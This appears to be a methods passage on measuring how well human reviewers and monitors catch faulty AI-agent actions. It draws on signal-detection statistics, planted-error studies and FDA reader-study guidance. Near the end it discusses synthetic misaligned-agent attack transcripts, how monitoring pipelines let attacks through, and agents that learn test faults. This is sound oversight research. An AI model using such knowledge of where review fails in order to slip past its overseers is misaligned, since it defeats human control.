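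Agreement among experts is not always a good substitute for checking the facts. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) compared an AI judge's scores for teaching videos with those of 12 people with teaching experience. One video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI judge caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. If their consensus had been the answer key, the AI's correct objection would have counted as an error.

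Planted faults should vary in how hard they are to see, since poor evidence tends to hide the subtle ones first. In an agent log, one version of a fault might be plain from a single entry, another might require the reviewer to connect two entries, and a third might require four. The experimenter should keep the harm the same across versions, because more harmful faults aren't always easier to see. A leaked bank account number, for example, may do more damage than a thousand leaked invoice totals and still be harder to spot.

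### Planted errors in EduPanel

Dong and colleagues also used EduPanel to test whether experts notice when the AI is wrong. The 12 experts first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on each of ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

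The researchers planted 34 errors and then dropped 8, because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The remaining 26 produced 312 judgements. The researchers compared these with 960 judgements of 80 unaltered scores, each within one point of the correct score. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as catching an error. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. The d′ and c values in the table follow from the published rates.

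| Distance of the planted score from the original | Caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 | 0.58 |

Larger errors were easier to catch, but the experts missed even the largest almost half the time. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77. A single researcher who had seen both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments set the correct scores. This is a weakness, but the area stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 under four other ways of setting them.

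The effect of size is less certain than it appears in the table, because the small and large errors came from different items. On a scale from 1 to 5, a four-point error is possible only when the original score was a 1 or a 5, so the largest errors were all on items the AI had judged very bad or very good. A better test would be to plant the same error at several sizes and show each size to different people. The comparison also left out borderline cases, since every planted score was at least two points from the original and every sound score was within a point of the truth, so the AI's ordinary mistakes may be harder to catch than the planted ones.

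Experts revised their own scores in 21% of the judgements on planted errors and 17% of those on sound scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognised a problem without changing their rating. But the experts had set their own scores before they saw the AI's, so an expert who had scored a video correctly had no reason to change that score after rejecting the AI's wrong one. The experiment also gave them no way to stop the wrong score from being used. In a test of people who review agents, flagging an action should have a consequence, such as blocking it. The experimenter should record suspicion separately, because some reviewers may think a request is probably faulty and approve it anyway.

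EduPanel's two-stage design has another weakness. Experts' scores became more accurate after they saw the AI's, but the scores might also have improved if the experts had just looked at them again. The FDA notes that readers may also put less effort into a first reading if they know they will get help afterwards. It suggests randomly choosing some cases to end after the first reading, and telling readers which ones only after they have committed to an answer. A company could test an AI flag in the same way.

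### Separating discrimination from the threshold

The usual half-trial correction changes a perfect score by an amount that depends on the number of runs in the test. Ten hits out of ten become 95.5% (z = 1.69), while 100 out of 100 become 99.5% (z = 2.58). The batches in the example partly avoid this problem because each contributes ten faulty and ten sound runs to the analysis, whatever its base rate.

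The standard formula for d′ also assumes that faulty runs vary no more than sound ones in how suspicious they look. If they vary more, d′ changes even when only the reviewer's threshold has moved. This would happen, for example, if sound runs averaged 0 on suspiciousness with a spread of 1, and faulty runs averaged 2 with a spread of 1.5.

| Threshold (k) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ from the standard formula |
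|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 50% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 75% | 16% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 2.00 |

The reviewer distinguishes the runs equally well in all three rows, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87. Asking reviewers for probabilities reveals the problem, because each step on the scale gives another pair of hit and false-alarm rates. If the two spreads are equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. In this example the slope would be 0.67, the spread for sound runs divided by the spread for faulty ones. The FDA recommends using a measure based on the ROC curve for the main analysis and reporting hit and false-alarm rates alongside it. A study of reviewers' thresholds needs those rates just as much.

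The judgements also aren't independent. Some reviewers flag more than others, and some runs look suspicious to everyone. A mixed model allows for both:

P(flag) = Φ(−k + d′ × fault + reader + run)

Here, fault is 1 for a faulty run and 0 for a sound one, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The reader and run terms are random adjustments for each person and each run. Extra terms for the display estimate how much k and d′ changed with it. Hossain and colleagues fitted a similar model to the approval study, with adjustments for each participant and scenario. Such a model estimates all reviewers together, so it can include one with a perfect score without a separate correction. A fuller version would also let the benefit of a display differ between reviewers.

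Even so, c does not directly measure the reviewer's rule. In EduPanel, c falls from 0.92 to 0.58 as the errors get larger, but only because the midpoint moves. All three values use the same 10% false-alarm rate, so k is 1.28 in every row. Lee and colleagues explain that k is no more reliable than c when the noise may also have changed.

Keeping the evidence the same is a better way to test whether reviewers change their rule for flagging runs. The experimenter could show two groups the same logs with the same steps missing, and mark the gaps for only one group. If that group flags both faulty and sound runs more often than the other, it has probably lowered its threshold. Marked gaps might also make people read more carefully, so the experimenter should compare how long each group read and which entries it opened.

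### How many judgements the test needs

In the approval study, reviewers caught 67.5% of unsafe requests with the full log and 75.8% with the display organised by consequence. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the number of faulty items needed with each display is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [H₁(1 − H₁) + H₂(1 − H₂)] / (H₂ − H₁)²

where H₁ and H₂ are the two hit rates. With the unrounded rates, 81/120 and 91/120, this gives about 455. The study had 120 per display, which would detect such a difference only about 30% of the time.

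Those 455 items are enough to compare hit rates, but not to find out why the rates differ. That requires d′ and c, and their uncertainty also depends on the sound items. The variance of z(H) is roughly H(1 − H)/(nh²), where h is the height of the bell curve at z(H), and the same formula applies to F. The table gives the number of items needed with each display, based on the study's own results.

| Difference to detect | Full log | Organised display | Items needed with each display |
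|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 67.5% | 75.8% | 455 faulty |
| c | 0.35 | 0.19 | 640 faulty and 640 sound |
| d′ | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2,300 faulty and 2,300 sound |

A company would therefore need a much smaller study to show that a display helps reviewers catch more faults than to show that it helps them better tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The smaller study may be enough if catching more faults is worthwhile even when reviewers do it by flagging more outputs overall.

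All these numbers hold only if the judgements are independent. If each reviewer uses only one display and judges 20 faulty runs, and any two judgements by the same person correlate at 0.05, the number of judgements needed per display grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, from 455 to about 890. That requires 45 reviewers per display instead of 23. If every reviewer uses both displays, as in the four-batch example, differences in how readily they flag runs largely cancel out of the comparison. Twenty-four reviewers would then give 480 judgements of faulty runs per display, which might be enough if the displays help different people by similar amounts.

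Recruiting more reviewers doesn't make up for having too few faults. If 45 people all judge the same 20 faulty runs, the result may be precise for those runs but still be a poor guide to others. For this reason, the FDA asks for confidence intervals that account for variation between cases as well as between readers.

Planning a study around an earlier result is also risky, because the difference between these two displays could be due to chance. If the true gain were half the observed one, the company would need about 1,900 faulty items per display. It should plan the study to detect the smallest gain that would justify changing the display. It should also write down its analysis plan before collecting data, which the FDA recommends but Hossain and colleagues did not do.

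### From the test to ordinary work

Tests usually contain far more faults than ordinary work does, because a realistic proportion would be impractical. If one run in 200 is faulty, collecting 455 faulty runs would take 91,000 runs. The FDA accepts this practice but warns that readers who realise how common the disease is in the test may read differently. Researchers also have to recalculate the share of flags that are correct, using the real base rate. That calculation isn't enough if the hit and false-alarm rates change when faults are rare, as they do in visual search. The 10% batches in the example would give some idea of how much they change, though 10% is still much higher than one in 200.

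Hiding test cases in ordinary work avoids both problems. When Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms, each of the 100 cases went to only one radiologist, so each radiologist read about eight of them. A company could add recorded runs to its reviewers' queue, with the agent's action disabled so that nothing is sent if a reviewer approves a planted leak. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. With about eight cases per reviewer, the company can measure the team's performance but learn very little about any one person's.

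In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had originally read in the clinic. On the same images, they had performed better on average in the clinic, and their results had varied less from one radiologist to another. A laboratory test might therefore make reviewers look worse, and more different from one another, than they are at work.

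A later study found the opposite for overall performance. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) gave ten expert readers about 200 mammograms each from their own past work. The readers tended to score higher in the test than in the clinic, possibly because they caught more cancers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between the test and the original reports was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers could see the patient's earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they could not. When five other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, agreement between the two readings was only 0.77, so the test matched clinical decisions almost as closely as repeated readings of the same test matched each other.

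Soh and colleagues suggest that clinical performance looked better in earlier studies because radiologists had extra help in the clinic, such as ultrasound images or detection software. Their own result may also have a simpler explanation in how they selected cases. For each reader, they aimed to include ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixes the clinical hit rate at 50%. If readers normally catch more than half of cancers, their hit rate would tend to rise on any second reading.

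The two studies suggest that reviewers should have the same information in a test as they have in their job. If they can normally open report.csv, look at the agent's earlier runs or ask the user a question, a test that prevents this will probably underestimate how well they review at work. The studies don't provide a correction for estimating performance at work from test results.

### Choosing and protecting the test faults

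The result also depends on which faults the company plants. One monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the testers generated the cases. The FDA allows companies to add unusually difficult cases if such cases occur in the intended patients, but advises against choosing cases by how well the device performs on them. A company will overestimate how much an AI flag helps if it tests the flag on faults it already catches, and underestimate the benefit if it uses only faults the flag misses.

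The choice of sound runs also affects the number of false alarms, because routine runs are easy to approve and sound runs with unusual steps produce more false alarms. Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, used five reader studies that differed both in how common cancer was and in the mix of cases without cancer. A company could include a random sample of ordinary sound runs and report false alarms on those separately from those on the difficult ones.

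Test cases should also pass through every stage that real ones do. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitoring on synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many get past later filters and reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks, the filters kept 70% of those, and reviewers caught 60% of what they saw, the whole system would catch about 38% of attacks, but a reader study would measure only the reviewers' 60%.

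Test faults become less useful as people learn them. The FDA discourages reusing test cases, because both the software and its readers can become tuned to them. Companies that do reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often each one appears, use new readers each time and log everyone who gets access. Developers should see only summary results. This matters especially for AI agents, because an agent trained on the test faults might stop committing those but keep committing untested ones. The FDA also recommends retiring images from outdated equipment. Similarly, runs from an old version of an agent need replacing once the new version makes different mistakes.
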